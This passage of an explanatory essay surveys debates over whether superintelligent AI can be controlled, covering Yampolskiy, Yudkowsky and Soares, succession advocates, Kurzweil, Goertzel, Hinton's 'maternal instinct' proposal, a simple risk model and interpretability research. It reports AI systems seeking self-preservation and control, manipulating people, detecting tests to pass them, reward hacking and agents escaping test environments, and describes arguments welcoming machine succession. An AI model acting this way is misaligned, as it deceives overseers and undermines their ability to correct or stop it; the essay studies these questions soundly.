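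Yampolskiy's better defence is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe for ever. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine and called it a "perpetual safety machine". Small yearly risks do add up, as they do over a million changes to a machine's code, unless they shrink fast enough. But the comparison leaves out the risk of extinction that people face without a superintelligence, from wars, diseases and new inventions, which a friendly superintelligence might reduce. Both risks are above zero, so to choose between them we need to know roughly how large each one is.

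Yampolskiy dismisses partial safety, but a few pages later he partly accepts it. He describes an equilibrium in which people give up some of a machine's capability to keep some control of it, and says such a system could be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk".

He also argues that the risk is enormous, but for a different reason. He writes that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, and that the first general AI will in effect be drawn at random from those that are easiest to make, so there is practically no chance of getting a safe one by luck. This argument works only against builders who accept whatever design they happen to get. Almost every way of putting together the parts of a watch also fails to tell the time, and watchmakers succeed because they don't choose at random.

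Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had said something close to this in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Russell agreed that if somebody handed us a highly intelligent machine as a finished black box, our chances of controlling it would be about zero. But he said we face a different task, because people will be designing the machine. He made an exception for methods that guarantee their users won't understand the result, including the simulated evolution of programs. De Garis wanted to build his machines that way, so Russell's view supports his claim about those machines but not about machines in general.

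Yampolskiy answers with an estimate. A leading machine-learning conference drew about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as everyone else, they do 1,000 units of work out of about 10,900. That gives a 9 per cent chance that the first general AI comes from people who designed it with safety in mind, and a 91 per cent chance that humanity gets Russell's black box. Conference attendance is poor evidence about who will build what, and a careless team can still inspect the inside of its own machine. By relying on this estimate, Yampolskiy turns his case from a proof into a forecast of how engineers will behave, like de Garis's claim that builders would have to use evolution.

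Other critics have objected to Yampolskiy's use of the word "impossible". The proofs he cites from computability theory concern arbitrary programs, so Yudkowsky's reply about the bridge applies to them too. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, wrote that nobody should take phrases like "provably friendly" to mean a 100 per cent guarantee, since people can always make reasoning mistakes. So the advocates of Friendly AI had already given up the claim that Yampolskiy refutes. Yudkowsky once wrote that a relevant impossibility proof would have to show either that no AI can modify itself many times while keeping the total probability of failure low, or that nobody can tie its goals to the outcomes its programmers intended with that kind of reliability. Yampolskiy quotes this, but none of his proofs sets a minimum for the probability of failure.

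He has since come close to conceding the point. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey he wrote with the computer scientist Mario Brcic, concludes that deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, and that some of the theorems people cite are too specific, or assume too much, to apply widely.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, thinks the lack of a solution so far is little evidence either way. In his experience, researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem or prove it impossible within about ten years, and nobody has done either here. Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with those who say the problem has a solution. That seems right if the question is whether to build the machine, and in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) he argues that nobody should develop such AI without proof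 that people can control it. A person could accept that argument and still think that a proof may be found.

### Possible in principle, fatal in practice

Meanwhile MIRI, which had set out to build Friendly AI, lost confidence in the project. At the end of 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed, and by 2024 it had turned to persuading governments and the public instead. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but only for a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

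Their argument begins with those techniques. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing their inner workings, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown, not crafted". They expect that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it pursue goals persistently, because hard tasks require persistence, and that these goals will not be the ones the trainers intended. Their precedent, like contraception, comes from natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food. Nobody looking at early humans would have predicted that this would leave us enjoying sucralose, a sweetener with practically no energy.

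They then rely on Yudkowsky's old argument about scarce resources, and they expect a superintelligence to win any conflict. They also argue that humanity gets only one attempt, as with a space probe that nobody can fetch back for repairs after launch. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but their method has to work the first time they apply it to a machine that could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's argument has much in common with de Garis's, and both men expected builders to find out too late what they had made. They disagreed about whether this was inevitable. De Garis did not think any amount of time would help. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, we could probably build a superintelligence with the right goals in six months. Yampolskiy also quotes him as saying that with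 200 years to work on the problem, and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances.

They also differ about proof. De Garis objected that nobody could be certain of a machine's friendliness. Yudkowsky, who had once hoped for strong guarantees, wrote in the same essay that he would now accept a powerful AI that could do one decisive job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought present methods could not meet even this standard. De Garis was certain that the problem had no solution but unsure whether disaster would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares think it can be solved, and are nearly certain of disaster if anyone goes ahead without a solution.

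This changes what each of them wants people to do. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban, which they see as a way to gain time. They suggest using that time, for example, to make some humans more intelligent, who could then solve the problem. This is roughly Vinge's and Warwick's idea, except that the more intelligent humans would make the machines safe instead of competing with them.

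### What the reviewers objected to

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, was sympathetic to worries about AI but thought the book argued for them badly. Her main complaint was that the claim about a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in ability, like the intelligence explosion Good described, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves in smaller steps, each generation will fail in ways that researchers can learn from before the next. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not depend on a leap. However gradual the progress, people will at some point face a system able to overpower them for the first time, and what worked on its predecessors may not work on it.

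Both have a point. If progress is gradual, the last harmless system would be much like the first dangerous one, so lessons from it would be more useful. But a weak system may only be imitating benevolence, as Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned, so good behaviour before systems become dangerous is limited evidence of how they would behave afterwards.

The philosopher William MacAskill called Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointing. He questioned its analogy with evolution because AI developers, unlike natural selection, can watch a system in many different situations, design its training to catch bad tendencies, and examine its insides to some extent. He accepted that training might still produce the wrong goals, but he accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating any wrong goal as fatal. An AI whose goals were slightly off, or that disliked taking risks, might prefer to make a deal with people.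 Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence with almost any wrong goal would prefer some other use of the Earth to leaving people on it. Nobody has shown that such goals are typical of what training produces, and much of the disagreement about the book is over whether they are.

Less sympathetic reviewers rejected the subject itself. Jacob Aron, in New Scientist, called the argument fatally flawed and thought people should worry instead about problems such as climate change. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, complained that the authors assume superintelligence is coming and offer little evidence for it. That is a fair criticism of the book's urgency, but it doesn't address the question in the title, which is what would happen if somebody did build a superintelligence.

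Several critics objected to the argument's certainty. It has about five steps: the systems will have goals, the goals will be wrong, the wrong goals will be incompatible with human survival, the machine will win, and there will be no second attempt. Someone who gave each step a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance of the conclusion at 59 per cent. That is much less certain than "everyone dies", though most people would still want to stop the project.

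## Why did others who shared the premise stay hopeful?

Several prominent AI researchers have agreed with de Garis that nobody can guarantee control of vastly superior machines, but they don't share his dread. Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Richard Sutton thought that replacement by machines could be a good outcome, and Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with them. Ben Goertzel wanted researchers to build early machines and learn from them how to make machines safe. Geoffrey Hinton hopes that machines we can't control might still care about us. Each of them relied on a further assumption that de Garis denied or doubted.

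### Children of the mind

The succession view holds that the replacement of humans by superior machines could be acceptable or even good. De Garis held it privately, as a Cosmist, but with a horror that its other defenders seldom show. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that living things once passed information to their descendants only through genes, but humans also pass on culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, though machines do more of that work every year. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next and no longer need human biology. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover".

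He did not see it as a defeat. In a passage Rasmus picked out when reviewing the book, he wrote that what awaits us is "not oblivion" but a future he called postbiological. In 1995 he told Wired that people could "build new children who are properly suited for the new conditions", according to Elon University's collection of old predictions about technology. Wired wrote in its headline that he wasn't worried because the robots would love us.

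Whether this is consoling depends on what one values about humanity. Knowledge and art could survive in machines, but the lives of particular people could not. A flood that drowned everyone in a town and spared its library would be less bad than one that destroyed both, but nobody in the town would choose it.

Moravec didn't expect the end to come quickly. Finney (1997) compared Moravec's forecast with de Garis's in a mailing-list message, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. De Garis expected war, whereas Moravec thought AIs in space would leave the Earth alone for some time while their own skills matured. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec imagined people living in comfortable retirement on taxes from automated companies, with laws to keep the companies in line. But Finney described the peace between Earth and space as temporary, and Vinge had already argued that competition would favour machines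 without such rules.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to remove the conflict between people and machines. Minsky (1994) answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children", and he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". He cited memory experiments in which people never managed to learn and later recall more than about 2 bits a second for any length of time. At that rate, a person learning twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky concluded that people would have to extend their brains and eventually replace them, which he regarded as a continuation of human evolution.

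Calling machines our children doesn't make them resemble us. Human children inherit their parents' nature as well as their culture, which is a large part of why parents can expect to understand them. Minsky seems to have noticed this difference, because he asked what our "mind-children" should know and who should decide their attributes, though he left both questions open.

The most prominent defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He has argued for the view in public since 2023. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession is inevitable:

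1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said the successors might be AIs or AI-enhanced people. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, and de Garis could have accepted them too, since he expected the Cosmists to win eventually. But the argument only supports a prediction about who will have power. It doesn't give anyone a reason to be glad about the outcome.

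Sutton gives separate reasons for being glad. He describes a universe that has gone from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now producing designed things. He calls animals and people "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He says designed machines are different because we understand them and can change them in new ways and at new speeds. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, he called for people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

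Today's AI systems don't fit this description very well. Engineers can copy them freely but understand little of what happens inside them, which by Sutton's own definition makes them more like replicators than designed things.

Patel objected that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, but nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis because they were family. He also said that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked what kind, because the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but they do try to give them good values, and Patel thought people could aim for the same with AI. Sutton replied by asking whether there are any values that everybody shares. He said he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and that most people have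 never had much control over atom bombs or even their own governments. He is right about control, but people with no influence over their government can still lose a great deal when a worse one replaces it.

Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps, which lead to succession whatever most people want.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. This is a serious point if such systems can suffer or have interests of their own, but it concerns how to treat the machines once they exist, so one could accept it and still decide not to build them.

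In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviewed Sutton for a podcast series about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. Using that phrase concedes Patel's point, because it implies that some successors would be unworthy. If the machines are unpredictable, their builders couldn't tell in advance which kind they were making.

### Joining them

Ray Kurzweil accepted the premise in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), granting that no protection against strong AI can be absolute because a greater intelligence will always find a way around a lesser one's precautions. He stayed hopeful because he expected AI to develop inside human bodies and brains. He thought it would reflect our values because it would be us.

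Kurzweil and de Garis discussed the question on the BBC programme "Human V2.0", where de Garis described Kurzweil as optimistic and himself as pessimistic. Both expected computers to surpass the human brain by an enormous factor, but they disagreed about whether a human who merged with a machine would still be one of us. De Garis thought not, because the machine part would swamp the human one.

Minsky had described how the merger might go. Surgeons would connect new components to the brain, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves, and later replace the brain itself. They wouldn't need to copy every molecule, because most of what happens inside a part of the brain doesn't affect the larger parts that depend on it. A replacement would only need to have the same important effects on its neighbours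 as the original. If a million construction machines each built a thousand parts a second, they could assemble a trillion components in about 17 minutes. The person would then be a machine, but would keep the knowledge and mental processes that Minsky thought make up an identity.

All of this needs far more knowledge of the brain than anybody has. Today's implants help paralysed patients move a cursor or speak through a computer, but nobody has used one to make a healthy person cleverer. An independent AI may well arrive first, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull or wait for medical trials.

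Even if merger came in time, de Garis's swamping objection would remain. Suppose the human and machine parts of a mind start with equal power, and the machine part doubles every year. After twenty years the human part supplies about a millionth of the total. But a small part can direct a large one. Hunger and fear depend heavily on small, ancient regions of the brain, and the much larger cortex often works out how to satisfy them. Similarly, the machine part of an enhanced woman's mind might use its far greater abilities to get whatever her original brain wanted.

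To be friendly, the machine part of a merged mind would have to understand what the person wants, keep wanting to serve her as it grew, and not simply change her wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Merger therefore still leaves the problem of building a superior mind that stays friendly to a weaker one, but inside one person's head. That might make the problem easier, since she could add parts slowly and stop if she disliked the effects. But her judgement would be changing too, as Warwick expected, so she might approve of every step towards something she would have refused at the start.

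### Learning by building

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for machines with broad abilities like a person's, knew the Singularity Institute from the inside. For a time he had the title of director of research there, while the institute was helping to fund his own open-source project. In October 2010 he published a criticism of its main idea. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the view that an AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. So he put one together himself, out of four claims:

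- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast, in what he called a "hard takeoff", and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- If a hard takeoff starts from any machine without a provably friendly design, the result will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

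He agreed that the conclusion follows, but he doubted some of the claims behind it. He found the first reasonably plausible. He thought the second was wrong, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they must be fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. He said he had no strong sense of the odds that the fourth claim was true.

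He came close to agreeing with de Garis that safety could not be guaranteed. He doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI, partly because a proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. He also thought "friendliness" was too vague to turn into a precise mathematical goal. And he strongly suspected that any highly intelligent machine with a realistic amount of computing power would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computation to be practical.

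In the full essay, which the technology think tank IEET republished, Goertzel proposed to learn by experiment. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot maids, and study their intelligence and ethics to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing because of the risks, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

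This is how most engineering makes progress, and it can produce evidence that argument alone cannot. But early machines would have to be a reliable guide to later ones, and Hinton has since given a reason to doubt that. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report on a talk he gave in Tenerife, he worries that an AI may notice it is being tested and change its behaviour to pass. He jokingly calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

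The plan also requires that people can still stop if the experiments go badly, and Goertzel's essay contradicts itself on whether they can. He lists a pause among the possible next steps, but a few paragraphs later he writes that humanity "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he is right about that, people might learn from the experiments that they ought to stop but have no way to do so.

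Goertzel also argued that people die because of delay. When commenters on his blog compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust, he answered that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are killing his grandmother, since AGI could help to cure diseases. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose, very generously, that an AGI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it was switched on. A one-year delay would still save more lives than were lost by waiting if it reduced the chance of extermination by more than 0.75 percentage points, even counting only people now alive. So Goertzel's argument counts against long delays that achieve nothing, but not against a short one that makes the machine much safer.

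In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Goertzel told Egan (2026), in the CNN report *Godfather of AI*, "These models are not evil. They're amoral." He said the incidents showed how important it is to instil morals in AI and make it care about humanity. In 2010 he had thought it possible that great intelligence brings a sense of connection to the universe, and so a reluctance to crush other minds. He had never been confident of this, and the behaviour of machines far below the superhuman level can't refute it. But in 2026 he put more emphasis on the builders' role in making AI care about humanity.

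### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that technology companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton thought much smarter systems would find ways around any such controls, and could one day manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He expected any intelligent agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control.

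Hinton looked for a case in which a less intelligent creature controls a more intelligent one. He could think of only one, a mother and her baby, and he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. The baby can't force its mother to do anything, but its crying affects her because she cares about it. In de Garis's terms, Hinton gave up on control and put all his hope in friendliness. He said that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He meant this as a recommendation, but it also describes the danger, because people couldn't get rid of an AI that treated them badly.

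Geoffrey Hinton developed the idea in a 2026 talk in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he wanted AIs to care more about us than about themselves, and to want humans to realize their "full but rather limited potential". He also thought that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones.

Hinton's plan depends on goal preservation just as Friendly AI does. In Tenerife he said that builders should design a machine so that it would not want to remove its caring impulse, even if it could rewrite its own code. He compared such a machine to a mother who would like to sleep through her baby's crying but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is the same argument as the one about Gandhi's pill. In 2025 Hinton had said only that "most of them" wouldn't want to get rid of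 the instinct, which falls short of a guarantee and leaves the caring machines to restrain the others.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to give a machine such an instinct. Hinton admitted this in 2025, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) also points out that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first.

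*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests the idea on a very small scale, in a simulated world where a few people get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" program can bring them water or do a task of its own for a reward. Anyone who doesn't get water within two steps is harmed, and sometimes the water is poisoned. If it is poisoned and two steps remain, the child must swap the water at once and serve it on the next step, because doing its own task first would leave too little time to help safely. A "mother" program blocks harmful choices and trains the child to score the acceptability of every action between 0 and 1. The mother then leaves, and the child takes whichever action earns the most reward among those that score at least a half.

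The most useful part of Balogh's work is how it combines care and self-interest. Balogh's child rules out unacceptable actions before comparing rewards, so no reward can bring them back. A program that instead multiplied the reward for each action by its care score could still choose to ignore someone who needed help. With made-up numbers, helping might have a reward of 1 and a score of 1, which gives 1, while ignoring the person might have a reward of 10 and a score of 0.2, which gives 2. Subtracting a fixed penalty for harm would also fail once the reward for harm became large enough. Machines need something like Balogh's method if they are to care about us more than about themselves, whatever the temptation.

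In one set of trials the child did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even though it kept learning after the mother had left. But the child only has to judge 27 kinds of situation in the simulated world. It also can't alter the rule that rules out harmful actions or the check that limits what later learning can change. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism if it could remove it, and de Garis doubted that it would.

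Others have objected to the comparison itself. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questioned the science behind an innate maternal instinct. Some human mothers neglect or abandon their babies, especially in desperate conditions, so even the best natural example of a far more capable being caring for a less capable one is not completely reliable. Hinton could reply that he needs only an example of such care, not a theory of motherhood. But evolution made mothers care, and nothing similar makes a machine's success depend on people's well-being. Companies keep the machines that customers pay for, and customers may pay for something quite different from care.

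Even if Hinton's proposal worked, it might be undesirable. Fei-Fei Li, another leading computer scientist, told CNN that he had framed the problem wrongly and that nobody should have to give up human dignity. Stuart Russell warned of "enfeeblement", in which people forget how to run their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), a philosopher, builds on this warning in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, arguing that people learn to care about things through practice, by letting something unexpected move them, putting a vague concern into words, committing themselves without knowing how it will turn out, and making promises to one another. If a machine always picks the best option, writes the difficult letter and settles the arrangements, people get less of this practice, and in the end little may matter to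 them.

This is an objection to machines that spoil people, but not to every caring machine. Rousse says a good caregiver helps the other person become independent, so a good machine mother would sometimes refuse to help. The comparison with a baby is still imperfect, because babies grow up, while Hinton's humans, with their "limited" potential, would stay dependent for as long as the machines were in charge.

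*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the AI as the child rather than the parent. It argues that people probably can't contain a developing AGI by control, so they should start with close control and relax it gradually, as parents do. But parents can relax control at ages that suit most children because millions of other parents have done it before them, and nobody has that experience with artilects.

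### What each camp adds

The table compares what these people add to the shared premise. The Terran and Cosmist rows give the two sides of de Garis's own argument.

| Camp | Value of machine successors | Likely attitude of greater minds | Can people stop the building? | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrans | Can't make up for the loss of humanity | Unknown, perhaps hostile | Yes, by force, if they act early | None |
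| Cosmists | Far greater than humanity's | Unknown, perhaps hostile | Not for ever | Even extinction |
| Succession (Moravec, Minsky, Sutton) | High, because they are our offspring | Moravec hoped for goodwill; Sutton expects good and bad possibilities | No | No stated limit |
| Merger (Kurzweil) | High, because they are us | Ours, because they grow out of us | No | Some, given the benefits |
| Experiment (Goertzel) | Considerable, but humans who want to stay human should be able to | Unknown until people study early machines | No | Some, weighed against the cost of delay |
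| Care (Hinton) | Not part of his argument | Bent on control, unless people make them care | Probably not, though he supports a ban on superintelligence | Some, if people can make the machines care |

All the hopeful camps doubt that anyone can stop superior machines from being built. The lack of a guarantee that they will be friendly then matters less, because people will go ahead without one. Builders can also argue that if they held back, more careless people would get there first. But inevitability can't be the source of the hope, because de Garis also expected the Cosmists to win in the end, and he had nightmares about it. He and the hopeful camps disagree mainly about how valuable the machines would be and how they would treat us.

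### How much risk is too much?

None of these authors worked out how the value of the machines affects the risk a person should accept. In a simple model with made-up numbers, that value alone can determine the answer.

Let the present world be worth 1. Let A be the value of the machines in themselves, B the value of the benefits they would bring to humans, and p the chance that they exterminate humanity. If nobody builds them, the world stays at 1. If somebody builds them and all goes well, it is worth 1 + A + B. If they exterminate humanity, only the machines are left, and the world is worth A. Building therefore has an expected value of

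(1 − p)(1 + A + B) + pA = A + (1 − p)(1 + B).

This is greater than 1 when p is below (A + B)/(1 + B).

| Value of machines (A) | Benefits to humans (B) | Building is better when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% (never) |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | any | 100% |

If A and B are both 0, no risk is acceptable because there is nothing to gain. Someone who cares only about humans, and thinks the machines would make the world twice as good for them, should accept any risk below 50 per cent. If A is 1, any risk short of certain extermination is acceptable, and if A is greater than 1, even certain extermination is acceptable. De Garis's Cosmists reason like this, and his story about the visitor who stops bacteria from evolving relies on the same reasoning. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the machines, including the chance that they kill everybody,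 and still disagree about whether to build them.

The merger camp, including Kurzweil and Minsky, would not put all the machines in a separate group from humans, because they would count people who had turned themselves into machines as human. If everyone on Earth did that, they would consider it a success, while a Terran might consider it an extermination that the victims had agreed to.

The limit for the Cosmists assumes that the machines are worth as much if they kill everybody as if they don't. Patel's remark about the Nazis suggests otherwise. Suppose that friendly machines are worth 1, B is also 1, and machines that exterminate people are worth nothing. Building then gives 3 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't, so it is better than a world worth 1 only when p is below two-thirds. However valuable the friendly machines are, the limit never quite reaches 100 per cent.

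The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting. Building now with a 10 per cent chance of extermination might be better than never building, but much worse than building in twenty years with a 1 per cent chance. This may be partly why Hinton supports a ban. He told his Toronto audience that he "optimistically" puts the risk of extinction below 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, with A = 0, building is worthwhile in the model if the benefits are worth more than about 18 per cent of the present world, and he thinks they will be very large. But anybody who expects safety research to reduce the risk has good reason to wait for it.

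The model also omits harms short of extermination, such as the enfeeblement Rousse describes. It treats p as a known number, although de Garis had his Terrans ask how anyone could calculate it.

Above all, the model leaves out consent. It adds up gains and losses across everybody, regardless of who chose to take the risk. With A = 0 and B = 1, a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone is acceptable in return for doubling the value of the world. Some people might accept that bet for themselves, but the builders would be making it for everyone. De Garis's Terrans raise this objection when they call the Cosmists supremely selfish for risking other people's lives as well as their own. People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three-quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist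 friends wanted centuries more. A promise of immortality is worth a great deal to those scientists, but it doesn't compensate people who think life is already too long for a risk of dying.

### Too strange to predict

If a mind is too strange for anyone to predict, nobody can predict that it will be kind or that it will be hostile. Goertzel saw this when he suggested that great intelligence might bring respect for other minds, and added that he was no more certain of it than of its opposite. This undermines Moravec's confidence, if he really thought that the robots would love us, but not de Garis's claim that friendliness can't be relied on, because that claim doesn't predict how the machines will behave.

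Not knowing the answer doesn't make the odds even, however. Someone who doesn't know the code for a four-digit lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it on her first guess, not a 50 per cent chance, because only one of the possible codes works. To know what to expect of a strange mind, we would need to know what share of its possible goals are good for humans.

Yudkowsky thinks very few of a machine's possible goals would be safe for humans, because resources are scarce. He argues that even most goals that have nothing to do with us would be bad for us, and his argument doesn't require predicting the machine's thoughts.

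Goertzel found this reasonably plausible for a mind drawn at random, but builders don't choose at random. They also now train their machines on enormous quantities of human writing, so the resulting goals should be a very unrepresentative sample of all possible goals. Counting goals can't settle the matter, because there are infinitely many and any percentage depends on how much weight each one gets. If simple goals get more weight, human welfare looks rare, since describing it takes so much detail. If the goals that training tends to produce get more weight, the answer depends on what training does, which people have to find out by observation.

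A machine might also need very little goodwill to spare us. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share. If it cared about people even slightly, that might be enough. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a man with 170 billion dollars won't give you 77 dollars just because you ask, although that is about the same fraction of his wealth. He doesn't dislike you, but he has other uses for the money, and many other people would like 77 dollars from him too. But plenty of rich people do give money away, because they care about something other than themselves. So the comparison shows only that a machine that doesn't care about us at all won't spare us just because it would give up little by doing so. If it cares slightly, much depends on what it cares about, since it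 could satisfy a mild fondness for humans by keeping a few of them in a zoo.

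## What can existing AI systems tell us about the claim?

No existing AI system is superior to people on the scale de Garis meant, so his central claim is untested. But it rests on premises about how people would build intelligent machines, whether the builders would understand them, and whether the machines' goals would survive damage and redesign. Researchers can check these premises against existing systems that write software and run experiments, though these systems are a better guide to machines near the human level than to artilects.

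### Training instead of breeding

Engineers train the leading AI systems by gradient descent, which calculates how to change a network instead of guessing, rather than by breeding them. They start with random weights, give the network an example and measure its error. Backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats with new examples. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η × (∂E/∂w), where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is its slope with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

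A network with a single weight w multiplies its input by w. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16, so with a learning rate η of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The network then outputs 3.6, and the error drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3, which gives the correct output. De Garis's method would have changed w at random, and about half of the small changes would have increased the error.

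Gradient descent's advantage over breeding grows with the size of the network. If a network has n weights, a small random change typically alters the error by only about 1/√n as much as a step of the same size down the gradient, and half the time in the wrong direction. For the 256 weights of de Garis's stick legs, the fraction is one-sixteenth, so breeding works well enough. For a language model (the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude) with 72 billion weights, it is less than one part in 250,000. This is a large part of why builders have not had to use genetic algorithms. Somebody might still use them to build a machine far beyond the human level, but so far greater size has favoured gradient descent, whereas de Garis expected it to favour evolution.

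De Garis was closer to right about how well people would understand the machines they built. Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, the training examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the weights. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, without identifying what the weight does. It therefore has the property he called complexity independence and, like the evolutionary methods he used, produces things that nobody could have designed.

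The resemblance is closest in a later stage of training, when engineers have the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. As with the stick legs, only the score counts, so the method also reinforces behaviour that scores well for a bad reason.

Two features make language models easier to understand. They begin by learning to predict human writing, so they pick up many concepts that people already have words for. The gradients used to train them also let researchers calculate how any part of a model's internal state affects its output.

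### Looking inside a language model

De Garis doubted that Asimov's laws would work partly because a robot's makers would have to know which of its circuits represent a human being and which represent harm. Researchers can now find patterns inside a neural network that stand for particular concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes one method for doing this, called the Jacobian lens.

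A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its state is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in that state would change the final state, from which the model picks its words, at that point in the text or later. They then averaged the result over 1,000 pieces of text:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a state by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever writes them.

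For example, Claude correctly completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, which shows that the pattern helped produce the answer.

On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in two larger versions of Claude and 54 per cent in a smaller one. In a harder test, the same swap, such as China for France, had to correctly change the answers to several different questions. It did so in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. So the researchers can often find a concept and change what the model does with it, but they also often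 fail. *J-Space*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so evidence for the method doesn't come only from Anthropic.

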